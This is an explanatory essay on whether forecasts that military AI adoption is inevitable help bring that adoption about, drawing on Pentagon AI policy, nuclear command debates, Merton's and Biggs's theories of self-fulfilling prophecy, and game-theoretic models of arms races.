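# Are claims that military AI is inevitable self-fulfilling?

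## What is claimed about military AI, and what critics answer

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for tasks ranging from drafting memos to choosing what to bomb. Officials, officers and outside experts often say that its spread is inevitable, meaning that armed forces will adopt it whatever anyone decides. Critics answer that the people who say this help make it happen.

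In July 2025, on the eightieth anniversary of the first nuclear explosion, dozens of specialists in nuclear weapons met in Chicago to brief a group of Nobel laureates. Matthew Gault, a journalist who covers nuclear weapons, went there to ask the specialists about AI. The dozen or so who spoke to him thought that combining AI with nuclear weapons was inevitable and had probably begun, as he recalls in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, an essay for his podcast's site. His report for Wired came out that August as *Nuclear Experts Say Mixing AI and Nuclear Weapons Is Inevitable* (2025). One interviewee, Bob Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared AI to electricity and expected it to "find its way into everything", according to PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project*.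 Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state for arms control under President Biden, also thought the combination was inevitable, but she was less sure what exactly it would involve.

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, where the army educates its senior officers, went further. They wrote about what they call empowered military AI, meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently. They argued that planners should assume AI will surpass human decision-making in war, which they called inevitable and nearer than most people expect. They accepted that they could be wrong. If decades of honest testing and hundreds of billions of dollars produced nothing better than the best human experts, the United States could conclude that such AI does not work. But a country that ran that test would have spent decades acting on the assumption that AI would surpass humans.

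Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made a similar argument in an order to his senior leaders, an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He told them that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". They had to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend, so he was asking them to field systems that might not do so rather than wait for better ones. He offered no estimate of either risk. His ranking of the two risks depends heavily on there being a race, since an army loses much less by being slow if its rivals are slow too.

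Most of the memorandum sets out ways to adopt AI faster. Hegseth wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute, and he made funding for military exercises that make no real use of AI subject to review. The Navy's strategists later adopted the same trade-off between slow adoption and imperfect alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

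### What the terms cover

Much of what armed forces do with AI is decision support, in which software sorts information or proposes options and a person decides. Such software might summarise intelligence reports or compare routes for a convoy. Targeting means finding something, identifying it, deciding to attack it and striking it. AI is used mostly at the start, to pick out possible targets from more images and signals than analysts could look through. An autonomous weapon, once activated, finds and attacks targets without further human involvement. These uses are less distinct than their names suggest, because software that lists targets still counts as decision support when an officer spends only a few seconds approving each one.

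This is why the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, gets attention. A person is in the loop if the system cannot attack until that person approves, and on the loop if the person supervises and can step in. If nobody does either, the system is out of the loop, or off it. Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, as saying that a force that keeps a human in the loop will lose, although it may keep one supervising.

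Ingvild Bode, a scholar of military AI, doubts that keeping a human in the loop guarantees much. In her essay for Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues' *Myth, Power, and Agency* (2025), a collection on AI, geopolitics and war, she points out that working with a machine changes the judgement of the person checking it. People tend to trust the machine's answer, pay less attention, and lose skills they no longer practise. Someone accountable for a decision needs the authority, information and time to make it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may leave too little time for human checking, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

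Strategic command is the people, rules and systems through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear and other strategic forces. US Strategic Command is the American headquarters in charge of those forces. The technical part of strategic command, which includes warning sensors, communication links and computers, is called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Launch authority is the power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president holds it.

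States and experts broadly agree that people should keep control of nuclear decisions but differ over what that requires, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025). Lin (2025) prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to "human control" because they direct attention to the role a person ought to have. Nuclear-armed states have no agreed definition of either term, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out.

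### Adoption by late 2026

By early December 2026 the American armed forces were using AI regularly and on a large scale. GenAI.mil, the platform through which Pentagon staff use commercial AI models, had 80,000 daily users when it opened in December 2025 and 1.5 million the following June, according to The Decoder. More than two million people, out of a workforce of about three million, used it in one week that September, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. About half a million are heavy users, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that searches satellite, drone and radar data for possible targets, became a formal "program of record" in March 2026, a status that helps to secure its funding, according to Brian Hudson in *America's AI War Has No Civilian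 Stop Rule* (2026). US and Israeli forces were already using Maven in their war on Iran, which began on 28 February. With its help they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to put the services' scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, though a new command of this rank needs an act of Congress. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

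### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who calls military AI inevitable may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that armed forces will use some AI somewhere. A stronger one is that they will use it for a particular function, such as choosing targets or warning of a missile attack. The strongest is that AI will hold launch authority.

The numbers from GenAI.mil show that the mildest claim is already true, at least of the United States. Claims about particular functions have to be argued separately for each function. Maven's record in Iran shows that American forces use AI to find targets, but not whether they will let it judge a missile warning. Whether they will give it launch authority is a further question. A speaker can easily assume, without noticing, that one of the other claims is as certain as the mildest one.

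Latiff's comparison with electricity supports a much weaker claim than his "everything", which taken literally would include the power to launch. Electricity runs through every missile silo but makes no decisions there. The Chicago specialists as a group claimed that AI will have some function in nuclear forces but did not settle which, so Stewart could be sure it would happen and unsure what it would mean. She counted an AI decision maker among the risks that everyone in the field recognises, but she also thought it a mistake to cut AI off entirely. According to PC Gamer, the experts wanted people to keep deciding whether to use the weapons. The laureates wanted this too, and their closing declaration called for human control over nuclear command and for at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force.

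General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, said in a 2024 speech that his forces needed AI. He was requesting it for certain functions. Joshua Keating, a journalist working on the subject, told Lawfare in July 2026 that a former head of the command had assured the public it was not building WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

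Hill and Gerras call it "inevitable" that AI will outperform human commanders, then argue that adoption will follow because rivals will want it. Their claim concerns a grave function, the decision to kill in battle, and they do not mention nuclear weapons. Hegseth's memorandum also discusses functions. One of its seven flagship projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of an attack, from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Another project concerns deterrence, but the description is too vague to show what it involves. The public text does not mention nuclear launch, though it refers to classified annexes. Hegseth's predictions also differ from Latiff's because he has the authority to order what he predicts.

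Nobody in this group forecasts that a machine will hold launch authority. But some specialists worry that the people who hold it could gradually come to rely on AI so heavily that they launch when it advises them to, according to Al-Sibai in *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*. The outcome would be much the same, even though those people would formally keep their authority.

### The charge and the reply

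Csernatoni and colleagues make the critics' charge most bluntly, in a collection that grew out of a seminar in The Hague in May 2024. They write of "the self-fulfilling prophecy of inevitable AI-driven militarism"; a self-fulfilling prophecy is, roughly, a belief that causes the behaviour that makes it true. On their account, the inevitability is an appearance kept up by storytelling. Officials talk of a race, companies promise a revolution, investors fund both, and people's decisions come to look like events that nobody chose. Elke Schwarz, one of the contributors, adds that people who claim to know the future get to say what it will need, and that technology executives who do so often have a product to sell. Marijn Hoijtink observes that failures do little to weaken the story, because armed forces that treat war as an experiment take a failed system as a lesson for the next one and never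 as a reason to stop.

These interpretive essays are good at showing who gains from the belief and how it survives bad news. They do not compare a military that held the belief with a similar one that did not, which is the sort of comparison that would show how much of the adoption the belief caused. The contributors also do not all agree. Jon Lindsay argues that heavier reliance on AI makes human judgement and institutions more important in war, so even a force full of AI would not be the one its enthusiasts imagine.

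*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, June 2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, instead criticises the idea that AI, both civil and military, is a race between the United States and China. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), which published the essays, says their common charge is that the race idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling, by narrowing the choices politicians think they have. On this view, the idea can bring about the race, and military adoption would be one result. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competitions as firmly as any real need abroad. Verity Harding, who led the project, thinks competition between nations over AI is inevitable, but she objects to calling it an arms race because she thinks the label feeds nationalism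 and closes off chances to cooperate.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that the two powers are in an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. But he still thinks competitive pressure might force militaries to hand control to machines.

Defenders of the forecast reply that it is accurate, and that forecasting military AI does not cause it, just as forecasting rain does not make it rain. If the Chicago specialists were right that the mixing had already begun, their saying so in 2025 cannot have started it, though it may have affected the next step. Graham reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, made a policymaker's version of this argument in September 2026. He called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong answer to demands for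 a slowdown, because in his view the United States can halt only its own military AI.

Hill and Gerras anticipate the critics. They argue that people who say armies should not build such systems too easily conclude that armies will not, and that moral objections have a dismal record of preventing new ways to kill. They expect Russia and China to press ahead, partly because both have shrinking working-age populations and rulers who may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn on them. Neither condition would change if Americans stopped calling military AI inevitable. Russia and China's other reason is fear of the United States, which does depend on what Americans do. Hill and Gerras want the United States to be a leader in building these systems.

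## When a prophecy is self-fulfilling

Critics who call these claims self-fulfilling are using a term that the American sociologist Robert Merton introduced in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He wrote that such a prophecy starts as "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in a new way, and their behaviour "makes the originally false conception come true".

Merton illustrated the self-fulfilling prophecy with an invented bank that is flourishing in 1932. Some factory workers hear a rumour that the bank is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. The growing queue convinces other depositors that the rumour is true. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so this one fails within two days. The people who started the run can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour.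 Merton called this a "reign of error".

He thought wars could start in the same way. Two nations come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

### Two sequences that look alike

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, made the definition stricter. A belief has to lead to behaviour that makes it true, and at least some of the people involved have to wrongly think that it reflected a fact that was there all along. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil is gifted, and so gives the pupil harder material and more encouragement. The pupil does well because of this, and both of them conclude that the pupil was gifted from the start.

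Often the pupil is gifted, the teacher notices, and the pupil does well because of the gift. Biggs calls this an inductively derived prophecy, meaning that the belief merely follows reality. The teacher's beliefs and actions and the pupil's exam results are the same as in a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the results have a different cause.

The claim that rivals will field military AI fits both sequences. One example is the use of AI to choose targets, with American officials as the believers and China as the rival.

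| Step | The belief fulfils itself | The belief follows reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | China is going to field AI targeting for reasons of its own |
| 1 | American officials believe that China will field AI targeting | Because of step 0, American officials believe that China will field AI targeting |
| 2 | They therefore field their own | They therefore field their own |
| 3 | Because of step 2, China fields AI targeting | Because of step 0, China fields AI targeting |

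Officials who are in the left-hand column will usually think they are in the right-hand one. That is the misreading Biggs requires.

He also drops Merton's condition that the belief be false at the outset, and speaks of "false or arbitrary" beliefs instead. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it may make little sense to ask whether the crowd was violent beforehand, and more sense to ask what it would have done if the police had held back. The same applies to military AI, because China's leaders may not have decided in advance whether software should choose their targets. If they hadn't, there was no plan for Americans to be right or wrong about.

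### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test is whether the outcome would have differed had the belief been different and all else the same. For the left-hand column to be correct, American officials who expected Chinese restraint would have had to hold back, and China would then have had to hold back as well. The claim can fail at either step. American commanders might want the software anyway, because it processes more images than their analysts can. Or China might field it whatever Americans do, for the domestic reasons that Hill and Gerras gave.

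The charge also has a domestic version, which doesn't depend on what other countries do. Officials believe that their own forces will adopt AI regardless, so they stop asking whether the forces should, and the forces adopt it. This prophecy is easier to fulfil because the believers control the outcome. Biggs sees something similar in theories of society that both describe a future and recommend it. He parodies Marxism this way: "The revolution is inevitable, and so we should foment it!" Hegseth does much the same in his memorandum, where he predicts a race and then orders everyone to move faster.

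Biggs's other test, which he calls enlightenment, is whether the participants would act differently, and the outcome would change, if they came to understand the process. An American official who became convinced that China was copying American programmes would have a new reason to slow down. But Hill and Gerras count fear of the United States among its rivals' motives and still advise it to lead. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley, who rejects a halt as "unilateral disarmament", assumes that rivals would carry on without the Americans. If that assumption is wrong, he is misreading the sequence in the way Biggs describes.

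Understanding that a prophecy is self-fulfilling is not always enough to stop it, though. Millingville knew what was happening to his bank. A depositor who knew it too would still want to withdraw his money before the bank ran out, unless he could trust the other depositors to leave theirs in.

### Why people act before they know

People often act on mistaken beliefs without making them true, so a self-fulfilling prophecy needs explanation. Biggs first asks why anyone would act on a false or arbitrary belief instead of waiting for evidence.

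Sometimes nobody is in a position to challenge the prophecy. His examples are a pupil who accepts a teacher's low opinion and a prisoner whose torturers will not believe that he is innocent. Washington has no such power over Beijing, but many people who hear claims about military AI are in the pupil's position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, complain that AI developers make claims about their systems that nobody can verify, and that they have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that used to belong to regulators and elected representatives. It is therefore hard to refute an official who says that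 a rival's targeting software is far ahead, or one who says that it is far behind.

It can be rational to act on an alarming claim that is probably false if wrongly dismissing it would do much more harm than wrongly believing it. A depositor who empties an account at a sound bank wastes an afternoon, while one who trusts a failing bank may lose everything. Hegseth made a similar judgement when he ranked slowness as a worse risk than imperfect alignment. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on a more extreme form of this reasoning. The three recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

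But the comparison with the depositor holds only where adopting a system by mistake does little harm. That is roughly true of software that drafts memos, but targeting software that misidentifies people gets people killed, and a false warning of a missile attack could kill far more. How likely a rival's adoption must be to justify matching it depends on how much harm mistaken adoption would do.

Some people also gain by spreading the belief. In January 2025 Wang, who then ran Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive also argues that America must dominate AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*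 (2025) argues that companies also play up competitive fears to keep regulators away.

People can sincerely believe a prophecy that they help to fulfil. Biggs imagines several homeopaths selling remedies that do nothing by themselves. Those who believe most in their remedies get the best results, because their confidence spreads to their patients, and over time they drive their more cautious colleagues out of business. Sincere believers in an AI race could win contracts over doubters in the same way. But a company can also profit from a belief that is true.

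The strongest evidence that the race story is partly false concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people, and the superintelligence that might follow it. China's main plan for AI mentions neither, according to Transformer, though a government with little interest in superintelligence may still want AI that picks targets. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is trying to get to superintelligence first, but they think it may feel compelled to if the race story takes hold, which would be step 3 in the left-hand column. A remark at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai suggests how this might begin. A Chinese participant said that the American government's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The remark was about safety rules in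 general, and it reached Transformer through an American researcher, Samm Sacks.

### Forecasts, conventions and pretexts

An accurate forecast comes true for reasons unrelated to anyone's belief in it. Merton's example was Halley's comet, whose orbit does not change when astronomers predict its return. His story of a bank run, set in the Chicago panic of 1932, may be another example. Biggs reports that economic historians studying the American bank failures of the 1930s, including that panic, found clear differences between the banks that failed and those that survived, and that these differences existed before the panic. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that runs often destroyed them. Large depositors, who knew more about a bank's finances, kept their confidence in the solvent ones.

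This weakens Merton's own evidence that institutions can stop a self-fulfilling prophecy. He reported that an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, but only 28 a year did so in the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws. If most of the failing banks were in trouble anyway, calmer depositors can explain only part of that fall.

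Some military spending on AI also seems to come from beliefs based on what has already happened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that after drones proved decisive in Ukraine, armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems, defences against drones and AI for command. Even so, each army's purchases become evidence for the next army, much as each new person in the queue was evidence for the next depositor.

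People who follow a self-enforcing convention understand why it holds. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, and they know that this is the only reason. They switch sides without difficulty in France. Two governments that each said openly "we field military AI only because you do" would be in a similar position. They might still find it hard to stop, but neither would mistakenly believe that the other had been bound to adopt it all along.

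People sometimes cite a belief as a pretext for a decision they made on other grounds. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed Black people were inferior, and that the poor results of bad schooling then seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs doubts that the belief led to the bad schooling. He suspects that it was a rationalisation of hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have led to better schools.

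Khlaaf and Myers West similarly accuse developers of using "the pretense of an AI arms race" to discard safety standards that date from the nuclear age. Sacks told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If a general wants a system because it saves money and mentions China only to get it funded, his belief about China is not why he wants it. Critics who say both that the race is an excuse and that belief in the race drives adoption need to explain who believes in it and who merely uses it. Both claims can be true because, as Biggs points out, a cynical politician can still set off a self-fulfilling prophecy if other people believe him.

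### Kennedy's warning

A self-negating prophecy, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", is a forecast that fails because it leads people to prevent what it predicts. The best-known candidate in nuclear history is a forecast President Kennedy made at a news conference on 21 March 1963. Asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests, he said his hopes had dimmed somewhat, but he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and by 1975 fifteen or twenty (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

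Governments did act in the years after Kennedy spoke, according to Gard (2012), *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, a short history by a retired American general. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In November 1964 President Johnson appointed a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons, which had reported by January that the world was approaching a point of no return. Gard credits that report with preparing the way for the United States to lead negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them.

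It is much harder to say how much of this the warning caused. Kennedy had wanted a halt to testing since 1956, so the forecast may have been mainly an argument for a policy he already supported. Johnson appointed his committee about two weeks after China's first nuclear test, which would have worried him even without a forecast.

Kennedy's numbers were probably also too high to begin with. During the 1960 campaign he said that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). At the end of 1964, five states had the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was more than three years away. He may have meant the ability to build a bomb, in which case he was less wrong than he seems. The 1963 warning may well have helped limit proliferation by giving the public a vivid reason to support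 the test ban, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 25 and nine.

His wording still differs from a claim that military AI is inevitable, because "unless we are successful" told listeners that they could prevent the outcome. Even if two officials expect the same number of states to field AI targeting, the one who leaves out that condition gives listeners a reason to prepare for the outcome but no reason to try to prevent it.

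Houghton (2009), in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*, applies both ideas to theories about war. He argues that the democratic peace, the theory that democracies do not fight one another, has a self-fulfilling character, as does the commercial peace, which makes a similar claim about countries that trade. A government that believes in the democratic peace has reason to treat other democracies as safe and to encourage the spread of democracy, which should itself make war less likely.

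In 1993 the political scientist Samuel Huntington forecast a "clash of civilizations", in which conflict after the Cold War would increasingly follow cultural lines. Houghton considers this forecast self-negating so far, though he thinks it could still fulfil itself. But it may simply have been wrong. *Paradigm Lost*, a statistical study of conflicts within states between 1945 and 2001, found that conflicts between civilisations were less common than other conflicts throughout the period, including the decades before Huntington wrote. Nor did they become more violent relative to other conflicts after the Cold War. Calling the forecast self-negating would require evidence that people read it, were alarmed and behaved differently as a result.

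### What evidence would show it

Showing that an inevitability claim had fulfilled itself would take records from both sides. The American records would have to show that officials fielded a system because they thought a rival was certain to field one, and that they would otherwise have waited. The rival's records would have to show that its leaders were undecided until they learned of the American system. Minutes showing that they had already approved their own programme would suggest that the claim had not fulfilled itself. Governments usually keep such papers secret for decades, and even for the hydrogen bomb, which American officials debated in 1949, historians still have to piece together what each side believed about the other.

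The domestic version could be tested with papers from only one government, which might show officials abandoning a test or a limit on the grounds that adoption was coming anyway. Hegseth's memorandum comes close to such evidence, but we cannot tell from it what he would have ordered if he had not believed in the race.

Researchers have better methods for smaller questions, such as whether teachers' expectations affect pupils' results. In the school experiments that Biggs reviews, they told teachers that randomly chosen pupils were especially promising. Under the best conditions, 63% of these pupils then scored above the midpoint of the others on intelligence tests. The effect was real but modest, and other studies found that teachers' expectations are usually accurate. Researchers can't randomly assign beliefs to defence ministries. Without an experiment, statisticians can sometimes compare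 teachers' expectations with later results while holding earlier results constant. To do the same for military AI, they would need to know how strongly officials in many countries believed in its inevitability some years ago, and how capable and threatened each country was at the time. But few countries have large military AI programmes, they hide much of what they do, and most of their officials have heard the same forecasts, so there is hardly anyone to compare them with.

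A prophecy may also be only partly self-fulfilling. In another experiment that Biggs describes, researchers ran a website where people could download songs, and partway through they secretly reversed the popularity ranking. Users began to choose the songs that had been least popular, because they now seemed to be hits. Over time, though, the very best songs climbed back up. Belief in inevitability might similarly bring forward a weapon's adoption by several years without deciding whether armies adopt it in the end. The lost years could have been long enough to test the weapon properly or to negotiate a limit on it.

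## How beliefs about rivals can bring about adoption

An American official's belief that China will field AI targeting can change his own decision only if that decision depends on what China does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when it does.

### The adoption threshold

Suppose two states each choose whether to adopt a weapon, without knowing the other's choice. Each state attaches a value, or payoff, to each of the four possible results.

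| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | R | S |
| **Adopt** | T | P |

In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but to adopt if the other adopts. So R is greater than T, and P is greater than S. Let p be the chance, in one state's opinion, that its rival will adopt. Holding back is then worth (1 − p)R + pS on average, and adopting is worth (1 − p)T + pP. Adopting is better when p(P − S) is greater than (1 − p)(R − T), which rearranges to:

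p > (R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

The right-hand side is the adoption threshold. If the probability that a rival adopts is above this threshold, a state does better to adopt too. R − T is what a state loses by adopting when its rival holds back, and P − S is what it loses by holding back when its rival adopts.

Suppose the United States and China each get 4 if both hold back, 3 if only they adopt, 2 if both adopt and 0 if only their rival adopts. Adopting is then the better choice for an American official who puts the chance of Chinese adoption above one third. At 20%, he expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from adopting, so he holds back. Then he hears enough experts call Chinese adoption inevitable to raise his estimate to 40%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and adopting 2.6, so he adopts, even though he still thinks China will probably hold back. If his Chinese counterpart has heard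 the same forecasts about the United States, or sees that it has adopted, China adopts as well. Each side ends up with 2 instead of 4. Neither official has miscalculated, and each can cite the other's weapon as proof that the forecast was right.

If T is 5 instead of 3, a state gains by being the only one with the weapon. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by adopting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual adoption. Adopting beats holding back by 5 to 4 if the rival is certain to hold back and by 2 to 0 if the rival is certain to adopt. It is the better choice at every p, so claims about the rival don't change what a state does. In another game, a state wants the weapon only if its rival lacks it, perhaps because two such systems facing each other would be too dangerous. A forecast that the rival will adopt would then make the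 state hold back. Therefore, only in an assurance game can an inevitability claim fulfil itself by changing beliefs about rivals.

Critics who call the claims self-fulfilling in this way are therefore claiming that armed forces would rather nobody had the system. This is implausible for software that drafts memos, which saves an army time whatever its rivals do. It is much more plausible for a machine with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, since a state that adopted one would risk an accidental nuclear war even if no rival followed. People disagree about whether it is true of targeting software, and so about which game the United States and China are playing.

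Officials can also change a decision by making claims about the payoffs. When Hegseth told his staff that speed wins, he was in effect saying that S is very low. If S falls from 0 to −4 in the first example, the threshold drops from 33% to about 14%, and the official who thought adoption only 20% likely should now adopt. Fear of the weapon itself raises the threshold. If an accident-prone system is worth only 1 to a state that adopts it, whether or not its rival does, the threshold in the first example rises from 33% to 75%. The threshold also rises if a state could copy a rival's software within months, because it would then lose little by waiting.

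Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. They argue that a race to build it would be so dangerous that the United States and China face an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. Its payoff table seems to swap the results for building alone and holding back alone. Corrected to fit the paper's description, the table gives each state 10 if neither builds superintelligence, 1 if both do, 2 for building it alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 89% likely to build.

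But they also describe a case in which a much weaker belief is enough. In this case, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers China building superintelligence as disastrous as losing control of its own. A government concerned mainly with its own survival would go ahead, but it would hold back if it thought the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

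### How a small fear spreads

In these examples each state knows what its rival wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that are each unsure what the other wants and must decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Building has a cost, c, which may be political or moral as well as financial, and each state knows only its own. A state that builds alone gains a small advantage, μ, and a state that fails to build when its rival does loses d, which is larger than any possible cost. Most states would prefer that neither built. A few have costs below μ and will build whatever their rival does.

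These few aggressive states can set off a chain of reasoning that ends in a universal arms race. Suppose, for illustration, that d is 10, μ is 0.4 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Then 5% of possible rivals are certain to build. That 5% chance makes building worthwhile for any state whose cost is below 0.88, so 11% of possible rivals will build. An 11% chance makes building worthwhile for still more of them, and the share rises to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Leaders can work all this out before anyone builds, and the only stable result is that both states build, although there is a 90% chance that neither is aggressive.

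The chain reaches every state if costs meet what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every possible cost c, the probability that a state's cost is c or lower, multiplied by d, must be at least c. This holds when costs are spread evenly, but it fails when states with fairly low costs are rare. If 5% of possible rivals are aggressive and nearly all the rest have costs close to 6, a 5% risk leads hardly any other states to build, and the chain stops.

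Where the multiplier condition holds, the race happens even if nobody predicts it aloud, so someone who calls it inevitable is right, at least as long as the two sides do not talk. Where the condition fails and μ is small enough, widespread building and widespread restraint are both stable. The states end up with whichever they expect, so a confident public forecast could determine the outcome. In this model, inevitability claims therefore do the most damage between states that understand each other's motives fairly well.

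### What talk between rivals can change

Baliga and Sjöström then let each state send a message before choosing. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs or bind anyone. Since every state wants its rival not to build, one might expect all of them to promise peace and none to be believed. Asking the more aggressive states to say "Hawk" and the rest "Dove" doesn't help either, because an admitted hawk frightens its rival into building. Aggressive states would therefore rather lie, and the race goes ahead.

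A stranger arrangement does work. States with middling costs say "Hawk". These are the states that would build if they expected their rival to build. The most peaceful states say "Dove" sincerely, and the most aggressive say it insincerely. If both states say "Hawk", neither builds, because each has revealed that it isn't one of the most aggressive. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", the peaceful states hold back and the aggressive ones build. The middling states accept more races in return for knowing what their rival will do.

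This arrangement works because the middling states, which passed the fear along, no longer say "Dove". A peaceful state that hears "Dove" now has to worry only about the most aggressive states. If aggressive states are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from 100% to almost zero. An aggressive state will still sometimes deceive a peaceful one and build weapons while the other does not. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Hitler did something like this in 1935, when he signed a naval agreement limiting the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's.

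Talk makes this result possible but does not guarantee it. The model has other stable outcomes, including one in which the states ignore each other's messages and one in which they talk and still race about half the time. Talk achieves nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side will build regardless of what the other says. The model also treats each state as one person making one choice, while real governments adopt AI over many years and argue about it internally. Even so, it suggests that inevitability claims do harm partly by persuading officials that there is no point in talking to the other side.

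### What people say when a rival goes first

Surveys give some idea of whether people reason this way. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked Americans about autonomous weapons after giving some of them extra information. Among those given none, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary (Horowitz 2016, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*). In a lecture on his findings, he said that people's moral qualms went away "all of a sudden" when they learned that America's adversaries were already developing and deploying such weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He used a convenience sample,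 made up of people who were easy to recruit, so his respondents may not have been typical of the country.

Gallup found a similar change in 2025. Asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons, 39% of Americans were in favour and 48% were against. Asked the same question if other nations developed the weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% were still against. The 14-point rise in support suggests that about one American in seven thinks as if in an assurance game, though some of the original 39% may already have had China in mind. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Transformer lists among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race with China. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that the answers echo the way defence officials frame the competition.

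Gallup asked about developing weapons, not adopting them. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults that separated the two, 49% supported research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment and only 21% favoured deployment (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). Some people who would support developing AI weapons because a rival was doing so may therefore not want them deployed.

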